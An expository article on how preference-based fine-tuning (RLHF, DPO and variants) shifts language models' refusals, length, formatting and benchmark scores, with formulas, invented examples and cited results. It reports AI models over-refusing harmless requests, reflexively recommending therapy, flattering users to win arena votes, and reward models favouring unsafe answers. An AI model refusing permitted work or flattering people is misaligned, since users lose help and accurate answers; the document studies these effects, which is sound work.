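# Side effects of preference-based fine-tuning on the refusals, style and capabilities of language models

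## How preference-based fine-tuning works and what counts as a side effect

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same request, record which answer a rater preferred, and adjust the model so that its answers become more like the preferred ones. The rater may be a person or another language model. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022 and then for ChatGPT. Since late 2023, many developers of open models have used a simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO).

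A comparison records which of two answers was preferred, but not why. The preferred answer may have been more accurate, longer, better laid out or friendlier, or it may have helped where the other declined. Training makes the model more likely to produce whatever the preferred answers tend to share. This can lead to unintended changes, such as wordier answers, more flattery, more or fewer refusals, or weaker code. It is hard to establish whether preference training caused a given change, because it is only one of several training stages.

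### The training sequence

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model mostly just continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B, which was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same pretrained model, answered in two sentences and stopped.

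Most of the change in format comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For this stage of InstructGPT's training, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations written by hired contractors. But SFT includes no examples of what to avoid. When Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model on only the preferred answers from a preference dataset, the probability of the rejected answers rose too.

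The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and each ranking breaks down into preference pairs. Two contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so the labels are noisy.

Current recipes usually add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards an answer only when a check confirms that it is correct, for example that its final number matches the known solution or its code passes the tests. RLVR is not preference-based because the reward doesn't depend on raters' preferences. Tülu 3, from 2024, used roughly a million SFT examples, then a million preference pairs, then RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. According to Lambert, by 2026 leading developers run many rounds of training, and several train separate specialist models and then distil them into one.

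### From comparisons to a reward

Classic RLHF turns the comparisons into a score. It borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between two hidden scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to request $x$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An answer has a 50% chance of winning if the scores are equal, 73% if it leads by one point, and 88% if it leads by two. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these chances.

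A reward model is a language model modified to output a single number, $r$. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, which maximises the probability the model assigns to the recorded preferences.

The model under training then writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

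$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to answer $y$ given prompt $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts from the set $D$ and over the answers the model writes to them, and $r_\phi$ is the reward model, with parameters $\phi$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint, usually the SFT model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the model's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily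 this divergence counts against the reward.

This KL penalty exists because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those in its training data. Developers differ widely in how strongly they apply it. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. The penalty is averaged over the prompts in $D$, so it doesn't directly limit how far behaviour moves for other kinds of request, where many side effects appear.

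### Training directly on the pairs

PPO needs a reward model and a steady supply of fresh answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around both. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies the reference probabilities by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

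$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation also runs backwards and expresses the reward through the model: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, and both answers in a pair share the same $x$, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the model in training in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss, which training minimises:

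$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

$D$ is now the set of preference pairs. Each logarithm measures how much more probable an answer has become since the start of training, and the loss falls as the preferred answer's logarithm rises relative to the rejected answer's. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly change the parameters most. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less probable.

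*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that PPO trains the model on answers it generates during training, while DPO trains it on a fixed dataset of answers, which other models or people may have written.

SimPO (simple preference optimization) is a DPO variant from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*. It drops the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

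The formula divides by $|y|$, the length of an answer in tokens, so it compares average log-probability per token. A long answer has a low total log-probability simply because more terms go into the sum. When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length, the model drifted towards longer and worse text. The margin $\gamma$, usually between 0.5 and 1.5, is the lead that the preferred answer should have over the rejected one. $\beta$, usually 2.0 to 2.5, only scales the difference. It no longer ties the model to its starting point, and nothing else in the loss does. The method relies on a small learning rate and varied data to keep the model close to that point, and the measured divergence stayed low in the SimPO experiments.

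Three other names recur in this literature:

- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) adds to the ordinary SFT loss a term that lowers the odds of the rejected answer relative to the preferred one, in a single stage with no reference model.
- KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) learns from single answers marked good or bad, with no need for pairs.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a relative of PPO that scores several answers to one prompt against their group average, and it works with a reward model or with RLVR.

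### The alignment tax and the pull between helpful and harmless

Researchers reported unwanted changes in the first large RLHF models. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 did worse on several public benchmarks after RLHF than before it, a loss they called an "alignment tax". They reduced it by mixing the PPO updates with further training on pretraining text. The scores below are for the largest model (175 billion parameters), with worked examples in the prompt.

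| Benchmark | Pretrained GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (reasoning over paragraphs) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English translation | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

Ouyang and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty on a 1.3-billion-parameter model by raising $\beta$ to a hundred times its usual value. DROP and SQuAD scores still did not fully recover, and the reward dropped considerably.

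The InstructGPT paper also reports that the model hedged on simple questions. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The paper suggests this may be because contractors were told to reward humility. The model also followed harmful instructions more readily. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, the PPO model scored 0.427 on an automatic toxicity measure, compared with 0.285 for GPT-3 and 0.256 for the SFT model. During training, the contractors had prioritized helpfulness to the user.

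Bai and colleagues studied that conflict directly, using two datasets produced by crowdworkers. For one, the crowdworkers asked for help and picked the more helpful answer. For the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, which training then treated as the worse one. Reward models trained on only one dataset scored far below chance on the other. One trained only on helpfulness scored the harmless answer higher much less often than the 50% expected from guessing. Mixing the datasets largely solved the problem, especially for large models. Making harmlessness count ten times as much reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest reward model (13 million parameters), but by only 1.5% for the largest (52 billion).

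Their results on capabilities were more positive than OpenAI's. Small models scored lower on benchmarks after RLHF, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and scored about the same when it did. The small models' results carry a caveat, because the feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models were learning from answers quite unlike their own.

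### Refusals and how to count them

A refusal is an answer that declines the request. Moderation behaviour is how a model recognises and handles harmful or sensitive content, including through refusals, warnings and partial help. The refusal rate is the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that a model declines. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests, often because they look like harmful ones ("How do I kill a Linux process?").

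Bai and colleagues described a problem similar to over-refusal before over-refusal was routinely measured. Some of their early models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers attributed this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A model can easily learn to reply "I can't answer that", which is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. Their data also contained no examples of good replies to harmful requests, because the crowdworkers had been choosing the worst replies.

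An invented example shows why a refusal rate means little alone. Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless lookalikes.

| Model | Harmful requests declined | Harmless requests declined |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 80 | 5 |
| Version A | 95 | 50 |
| Version B | 90 | 6 |

Version A has the highest refusal rate on harmful requests, but it also declines half of the harmless ones, so much of its gain may come from a general reluctance to answer. Version B has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A program that replied "I can't help with that" to every message would have a refusal rate of 100%, higher than either version's. A fall in refusals also needs to be compared with the change in over-refusals, because a model that drops from 80 refusals to 75 while its over-refusals drop from 30 to 2 has arguably improved.

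Attack success rate is the share of adversarial harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Adversarial requests are worded to get past the model's refusals, for instance by placing the harmful request inside a story. Attack success rate and refusal rate need not add up to 100%, because they usually use different prompts and count different things. A model may answer a harmful request with useless generalities, which is neither a refusal nor a successful attack, or it may open with an apology and then give the instructions anyway.

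### Side effects and the choice of baseline

From here on, "side effect" means a change in an aspect of the model that the training did not target, measured against the checkpoint immediately before that training.

Whether a change counts as a side effect depends on what the raters were asked to judge. When a model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data declines more bomb-making requests, that change is intended, while its advice to seek therapy is a side effect. If refusals shift after training on general chat votes, the shift is a side effect, because the voters weren't asked to judge safety and may simply dislike refusals. Longer responses are harder to classify because some raters want the extra detail.

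The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. Ivison and colleagues started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Meta's Llama 2, and trained it with DPO on about 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the answers of two anonymous models. On their safety measure, where higher is safer, the pretrained Llama 2 scored 32.7, the SFT model 91.8 and the DPO model 67.3. The DPO model therefore scored 34.6 points higher than the pretrained model but 24.5 points lower than the SFT model, and only the second comparison isolates the effect of the preference training.

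Comparing the PPO model only with pretrained GPT-3 in the InstructGPT table is similarly misleading, because the difference includes the effect of SFT. On HellaSwag, the PPO model scores 3.2 points below GPT-3 but 1.8 points above the SFT model, so the drop came from SFT. On DROP, the stage that caused most of the loss depends on the prompt. With worked examples, SFT did not lower the score, and the PPO model scored about eight points lower. Without them, GPT-3 scored 27.53, the SFT model 15.79 and the PPO model 13.08, so most of the loss was already present after SFT.

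Even these comparisons are imperfect, because the PPO models started from a separate SFT run that is not in the table. That run made two passes over the demonstrations instead of sixteen and mixed in some pretraining text.

Many later experiments start from an "instruct" model that a company has already released, without knowing its full training history. Meng and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and called it an SFT model for simplicity, while noting that it was unclear whether it had been through SFT alone or the full RLHF process. Any change measured from such a checkpoint is the effect of one more round of tuning after an unknown number of earlier rounds. The starting point also limits what further tuning can remove. A released assistant with thorough safety training has many refusals to lose, while a model fresh from SFT on ordinary chat may have few. Two experiments can therefore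 apply the same loss to the same pairs and correctly report opposite effects on refusal.

### Capability profiles

A single total hides most of this. A capability profile lists a model's results by category instead, such as safety, coding and truthfulness. With invented numbers:

| Category | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 90 | 75 | −15 |
| Coding | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| Truthfulness | 55 | 61 | +6 |
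| Instruction following | 45 | 50 | +5 |
| Reasoning | 60 | 62 | +2 |
| Average | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The bottom row doesn't show the changes that training caused. The same thing happens in real results. When Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 on SHP-2, half a million comparisons scraped from votes on web forums, the average went from 56.8 to 56.9, but coding fell from 45.1 to 40.3 and truthfulness rose from 56.6 to 62.2.

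The same masking can happen within a category. The safety score in that work averages results from ToxiGen, which tests for toxic text, and XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them. A drop in the score could mean more toxic text, fewer refusals of harmful requests or more refusals of harmless ones, and it is impossible to know which from the score alone.

Finer categories each contain fewer test questions, so their scores are noisier. Having more categories also makes it more likely that at least one score will drop sharply by chance. A drop of two or three points in one category, from a single training run with no error estimate, is therefore weak evidence of a side effect.

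## What raters reward in preference data and public votes

Researchers can predict some side effects from the preference data alone, before any model is trained on it. Raters seldom record their reasons, so researchers have to work out which traits the winning answers share.

### Traits that win comparisons

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, started from a fixed list of 40 traits, such as "is more polite" and "refuses to answer the question". For each pair of answers, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) picks the answer that shows the trait more, or reports that the trait doesn't apply. The software then compares these picks with the raters' choices and calculates a number called strength:

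$$\text{strength} = (2a - 1) \times \text{relevance}$$

Relevance is the share of comparisons in which the language model could identify which answer had more of the trait. Within those comparisons, $a$ is how often the rater preferred that answer. Strength is relevance multiplied by $2a-1$, a version of Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with chance set at 50%. Strength runs from −1 (the trait always applies and always loses) to 1 (it always applies and always wins). In votes from Chatbot Arena, one answer had more structured formatting in 71% of comparisons and won 62% of those, which gives a strength of 0.24 × 0.71, or 0.17.

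Findeis and colleagues applied the method to three sets of human choices. The arena sample has 10,000 English-language conversations from June to August 2024. MultiPref has 10,000 comparisons, each judged by two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo. PRISM has about 8,000 conversations on controversial and value-laden topics, rated by a demographically diverse group. In the table, the first figure is strength. The percentage, calculated from the published kappa values, is how often the answer with more of the trait won when the two answers differed on it.

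| Trait | Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 (62%) | 0.23 (75%) | 0.09 (73%) |
| More verbose | 0.16 (58%) | 0.34 (68%) | 0.26 (64%) |
| More polite | 0.01 (51%) | 0.14 (71%) | 0.15 (63%) |
| More ethical considerations | 0.00 (49%) | 0.08 (66%) | 0.13 (64%) |
| Less harmful information | −0.02 (34%) | 0.02 (67%) | 0.05 (69%) |
| Refuses to answer | −0.05 (13%) | 0.01 (59%) | −0.05 (34%) |

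Raters in all three datasets rewarded length and formatting. Politeness and ethical considerations also helped an answer in MultiPref and PRISM, but made almost no difference in the arena. When one answer in the arena was less harmful than the other, it lost about two times in three.

This last result has low strength because the two answers differed in harmfulness in only 6% of arena comparisons. Weighting results by how often the answers differ is useful for describing a whole dataset. Without it, "is more offensive" would top the arena list on the basis of 70 comparisons out of 10,000. The unweighted figure matters more for side effects on refusal, because a model only needs to refuse a small share of requests, and on those the arena votes are about seven to one against refusing.

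The preference for verbosity also varied with the type of rater. In MultiPref, its strength was 0.30 and 0.32 in two samples of expert judgements, 0.37 in both non-expert samples and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. A developer who replaces experts with cheaper raters, or with a language model, can therefore expect a somewhat stronger preference for long answers.

These figures depend on how well Gemini recognises each trait. To check this, two of the researchers labelled ten traits by hand in 101 arena comparisons. Where Gemini and the researchers both marked a trait as applicable, they chose the same answer 88% of the time on average, but only 64% of the time for "is more factually correct". The finding that arena voters reward factual correctness (strength 0.11) is therefore less secure than the findings on formatting and length.

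### Finding traits without a list

A fixed list can miss traits that nobody thought to include. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, extracted the traits from the data instead. Their method has three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and the software subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-describes data using a few active features at a time, then expresses this difference through 32 features. On average, only four of them are active for any one pair.
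2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially active and describes the difference in a short phrase, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies that phrase to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these labels correlate significantly with its values.
3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the raters' choices, holding length constant.

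The regression for feature $j$ is

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is positive when answer A shows more of the feature and negative when B does, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. The coefficients $\beta_j$ and $\gamma$ measure the effects of the feature and of length, and $\alpha$ is a constant. Movva and colleagues convert $\beta_j$ into a change in win rate. A value of −31 points means an answer's predicted chance of winning is 31 percentage points lower when it has the feature than when its rival does.

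The analysis covered seven datasets and excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, so the results apply to advice, opinion, fiction and similar requests. In the arena votes, Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text) added 19 points even with length held constant.

A few simple features predicted preferences much better in some datasets than in others. The researchers measured prediction by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On arena votes, the features reached 0.700, compared with 0.716 for a reward model trained on the full text. On HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, they reached only 0.587, compared with 0.789 for the reward model. The features therefore captured nearly all of the reward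 model's predictive power on arena votes but less than half of it on Anthropic's data.

How a dataset's answers were produced limits which preferences its raters can express. The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets gave raters the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, and they differed in tone and in whether the model engaged with the topic. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with "diverse values", and those differed in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. If both answers in every pair comply with the request, the raters' choices contain no information about how they view refusals.

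In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability was associated with a 34-point drop in an answer's win rate, although 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that raters reasonably rejected these answers because the topic was irrelevant to the request. One user asked for an outfit for a formal event and got a suggestion to rent or buy second-hand. A model trained on these choices might learn to avoid sustainability even when a user asks about it. Movva and colleagues stress that their features correlate with raters' choices and may not have caused them, but a model can learn the correlation either way.

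### How votes treat refusals

Refusing the request had the largest effect of any feature in the arena votes. Other datasets point in different directions:

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate content | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement | +44 | 23% |
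| Tülu 3 preference data | Fulfils a request that breaks content guidelines | +10 | 15% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |

Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in what raters were asked to do. The harmlessness half of HH-RLHF labels the more harmful answer as rejected, whereas arena visitors write their own requests and vote for whichever answer they like. A visitor who asks for explicit fiction is unlikely to vote for a model that refuses to write it. Developers often combine preference datasets, and Movva and colleagues warn that these mixtures may contain contradictory signals about refusal.

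A refusal can lose a vote because the model wrongly declined a harmless request or because the voter wanted harmful content. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the refusal feature was most active and concluded that the refusals were usually correct responses to toxic requests, while the other answer often contained unsafe content. Dislike of refusals doesn't fully explain the preference for sexual content, which stayed the same after they removed every pair in which either answer explicitly refused (8.8% of the data).

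However, "unsafe" is a broad label here. The four arena examples printed in the paper are all requests for sexual or grotesque fiction, and none is a request for instructions that could help someone hurt another person. The votes are good evidence that arena users want fewer refusals of that kind of fiction, but weaker evidence about requests such as how to build a weapon.

*Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), a study of refusals in training data, is named for the main distinction between refusals, which is whether the model lacks an ability or judges the request improper. The arena features allow a rough comparison of how voters treat the two. In pairs where one answer claimed to be able to generate images and the other admitted it couldn't, the claim lowered the win rate by 3 points. Only seven of the 22 arena features predicted votes reliably, so an effect this small may be noise, but it gives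 no sign that voters punish an honest "I can't" the way they punish "I won't". The comparison also covers only one kind of technical limit. Sorting every arena refusal by reason would be a much better test.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained reward models with four extra inputs: answer length, toxicity, a refusal indicator and similarity between request and answer. Together these raised the best AUC from below 0.74 to 0.84, but each had only a weak effect by itself. A weak effect of refusal seems hard to reconcile with the 31-point penalty in the arena results.

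The dataset probably explains the difference. Oprea and Bâra used HH-RLHF, where a refusal tends to lose in the helpfulness half and win in the harmlessness half, so the two effects partly cancel in the average. The two HH-RLHF rows in the table show the same pattern, since raters penalised both compliance with violent or illegal requests and evasive answers. Oprea and Bâra also found that interactions between their inputs mattered, which is expected if the value of a refusal depends on the request. Their result is weak evidence of how arena voters treat refusals.

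### Changing the labels

Movva and colleagues then tested whether the votes against refusals affect a trained model. They swapped the winner and loser in the arena pairs where the refusal feature was most active, so that the refusing answer became the preferred one. They trained a reward model, based on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, on the original votes and on versions with up to 1,000 swapped pairs. The votes came from two public releases that contained about 240,000 comparisons before filtering.

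The reward model trained on the original labels scored 8.9% on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models give the best answer the highest score. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model had learned to favour unsafe answers. When trained with 1,000 labels swapped, it scored 46.2%. Accuracy on the other categories, including maths and instruction following, changed by no more than the margin of error.

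This is the most direct evidence that a small group of votes can drive a safety effect, because the rest of the data stayed the same. It also fits the fall in safety scores that Ivison and colleagues saw after training on arena votes. But the experiment stopped at the reward model, so it doesn't show how often a chat model trained against that reward would refuse, or whether it would start refusing harmless requests. Safety accuracy on RewardBench 2 also remained below 50% after the change. And swapping a label alters the data more than deleting it would, because the swapped label records a preference the voter didn't have.

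The same 1,000 swaps also changed the arena's rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. A lead of 112 points means winning about 66% of contests. The more recent, higher-ranked models tended to lose the most, which suggests that they refuse less often. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the best arena rating may therefore be selecting for fewer refusals, even without training on the votes.

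### How users judge different refusals

Refusals lose in votes between two answers, but these votes provide little evidence about which kinds of refusal people mind least. User studies test this more directly. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared people's reactions to several ways of handling a request, from full compliance to direct refusal. Direct refusals drew the most negative reactions on every measure. Partial compliance, which gives users some of what they asked for, drew reactions closest to those for full compliance.

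The participants also rated how ethically appropriate each response was. The type of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in these ratings, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%. The weak effect of intent is a problem for learning safe behaviour from ratings, because a sound refusal policy depends on whether a request is likely to lead to harm.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) summarises several earlier user studies with similar findings, in which users generally preferred a refusal with an explanation and alternatives over a bare denial. If preference data include such refusals, training could make refusals more helpful without making them rarer. But raters cannot reward them if every pair compares a flat refusal with full compliance.

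### Style control

The arena's operators have tried to remove one kind of bias from their rankings. In August 2024 they introduced style control, which estimates how much length and formatting contribute to a win and ranks the models with that contribution taken out. The ordinary ranking applies the Bradley-Terry model from the previous section to whole AI models instead of single answers. Style control adds terms for the style of the two answers:

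$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k \gamma_k\, d_k\Big)$$

$s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of the two AI models. Each $d_k$ is the difference between their answers on one aspect of style (length, headings, lists or bold text), and the coefficient $\gamma_k$ measures how much voters in general favor that aspect. The regression estimates all the scores and coefficients together, and the leaderboard then ranks models by $s$ alone.

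As an invented example, suppose models A and B are equally good, but A's answers are usually longer, and the typical difference in length is worth 0.3 on this scale. A then wins about 57% of its contests with B. The ordinary ranking attributes those wins to quality and puts A about 52 Elo points ahead. Style control attributes the 0.3 to length and rates the models equally. It can separate the effects of length and quality because the difference in length varies from one contest to the next, even between the same two models. If A's answers were always longer by exactly the same amount, those contests alone couldn't show whether length or quality won the votes.

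Style control estimates the strength of the models while holding style constant. *What's In My Human Feedback?* uses a regression of almost the same form to estimate the effect of a trait, such as refusal, while holding length constant.

The correction for length can go too far, because a longer answer sometimes wins by containing something useful that the shorter one left out. The regression accounts for the length but not the added content, so it attributes part of that win to length. In the *Feedback Forensics* trait labels, answers that Gemini judged more factually correct also tended to be longer, better structured and richer in examples. Some of that overlap may reflect Gemini's own bias, but no analysis of the votes alone can fully separate a preference for length from a preference for the extra content.

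Style control also assumes that all voters have the same taste. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of lists lowered an answer's score by 48 points on average, yet an estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. A single coefficient based on the average voter is wrong for that minority. It also makes the same adjustment for every kind of request, whether for a poem or a packing list.

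Style control corrects only for the traits in its formula. In spring 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the arena that differed from the model it released. Findeis and colleagues compared the two on the same prompts, using a metric called strength to measure how consistently the arena version showed more of a trait. The arena version scored 0.97 for verbosity and 0.96 for bold and italic text, which style control at least partly covers. It also scored 0.95 for enthusiasm and 0.92 for complimenting the user's question, which the original formula leaves out. The arena's operators added a separate control for sentiment in April 2025. Length and formatting terms don't correct for refusals either, so a model can still gain rating points by complying with requests that its rivals refuse.

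Style control adjusts the ranking but not the votes. A developer who trains on the published comparisons therefore still trains on votes that favor length, formatting and compliance.

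## How optimisation enlarges a slight preference for length, agreement or compliance

Many of the preferences in these votes are slight. In the arena sample, the more verbose answer won 58% of the comparisons in which verbosity differed. Training on such votes pushes the model towards higher reward, not towards the raters' ratio. Each verbose answer gets slightly more reward, so producing more of them always increases the reward, and only the KL penalty limits how common they become. When that penalty is weak, a small difference in reward can produce a large change in behaviour.

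### The exponential tilt

For a single request $x$, the KL-penalised objective is the average, over the model's own answers, of the reward minus $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Since $r = \beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, the two terms combine into one logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

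Dividing the denominator on the right by its total, $Z(x)$, gives a probability distribution, which is the $\pi^*$ from the derivation of DPO. The objective then equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the model in training. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Statisticians call this reweighting an exponential tilt. It multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one.

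Now divide the possible answers into those that comply with a request and those that refuse it. If every complying answer has reward $r_C$ and every refusal has reward $r_R$, then the odds of compliance at the optimum are

$$\frac{P^*(\text{comply})}{P^*(\text{refuse})} = \frac{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{comply})}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{refuse})} \times e^{(r_C - r_R)/\beta}$$

Suppose raters prefer compliance to refusal by 55 to 45 on some kind of request. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20. With $\beta = 0.1$, fine-tuning multiplies the odds of compliance by $e^{2.0}$, about 7.4. A model that refused 90% of these requests had odds of complying of 1 to 9, or 0.11. After fine-tuning, the odds are 0.83, so it refuses about 55%.

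The factor is the raters' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$, here $(55/45)^{10}$. The table gives the refusal rate at the optimum for a model that starts at 90%.

| Raters' preference | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance, 60 to 40 | 85.7% | 13.5% |
| Compliance, 55 to 45 | 88.0% | 54.7% |
| Refusal, 55 to 45 | 91.7% | 98.5% |
| Refusal, 60 to 40 | 93.1% | 99.8% |

With $\beta = 1$, the odds change by a factor of exactly the raters' ratio, and behaviour hardly changes. With $\beta = 0.1$, a difference of five votes in a hundred determines whether the model refuses over half the time or rarely. The arena votes, at about seven to one against refusing, are far more lopsided than those in either example.

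The 55 to 45 preference for refusal seems harmless in the table because the model was already refusing most of these requests. If the reward model gives refusals the same advantage on harmless requests that resemble them, a model that declined 10% of those harmless requests would decline 45% after training. The starting rate also limits how far behaviour can move. At $\beta = 0.1$, the 55 to 45 preference for compliance lowers a 50% refusal rate to 12%, but lowers a 99.9% refusal rate only to 99.3%.

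### When answers of one kind differ in reward

Refusals aren't all equally good, and neither are complying answers. In general, the factor is a ratio of two averages, each taken over the reference model's answers of one kind:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{comply}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{refuse}\big]}$$

The exponential gives the most weight to the highest-scoring answers, especially when $\beta$ is small. Suppose all refusals score 0.2, while 95% of complying answers score 0 and the other 5% score 1. Refusals then have the higher average reward, 0.2 against 0.05. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of compliance fall by about 11%, in line with the averages. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are multiplied by about 149, because the few high-scoring complying answers outweigh all the others. Average rewards are therefore a good guide to the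 direction of change only when the KL penalty is strong or the rewards within each group are similar.

### What the calculation assumes

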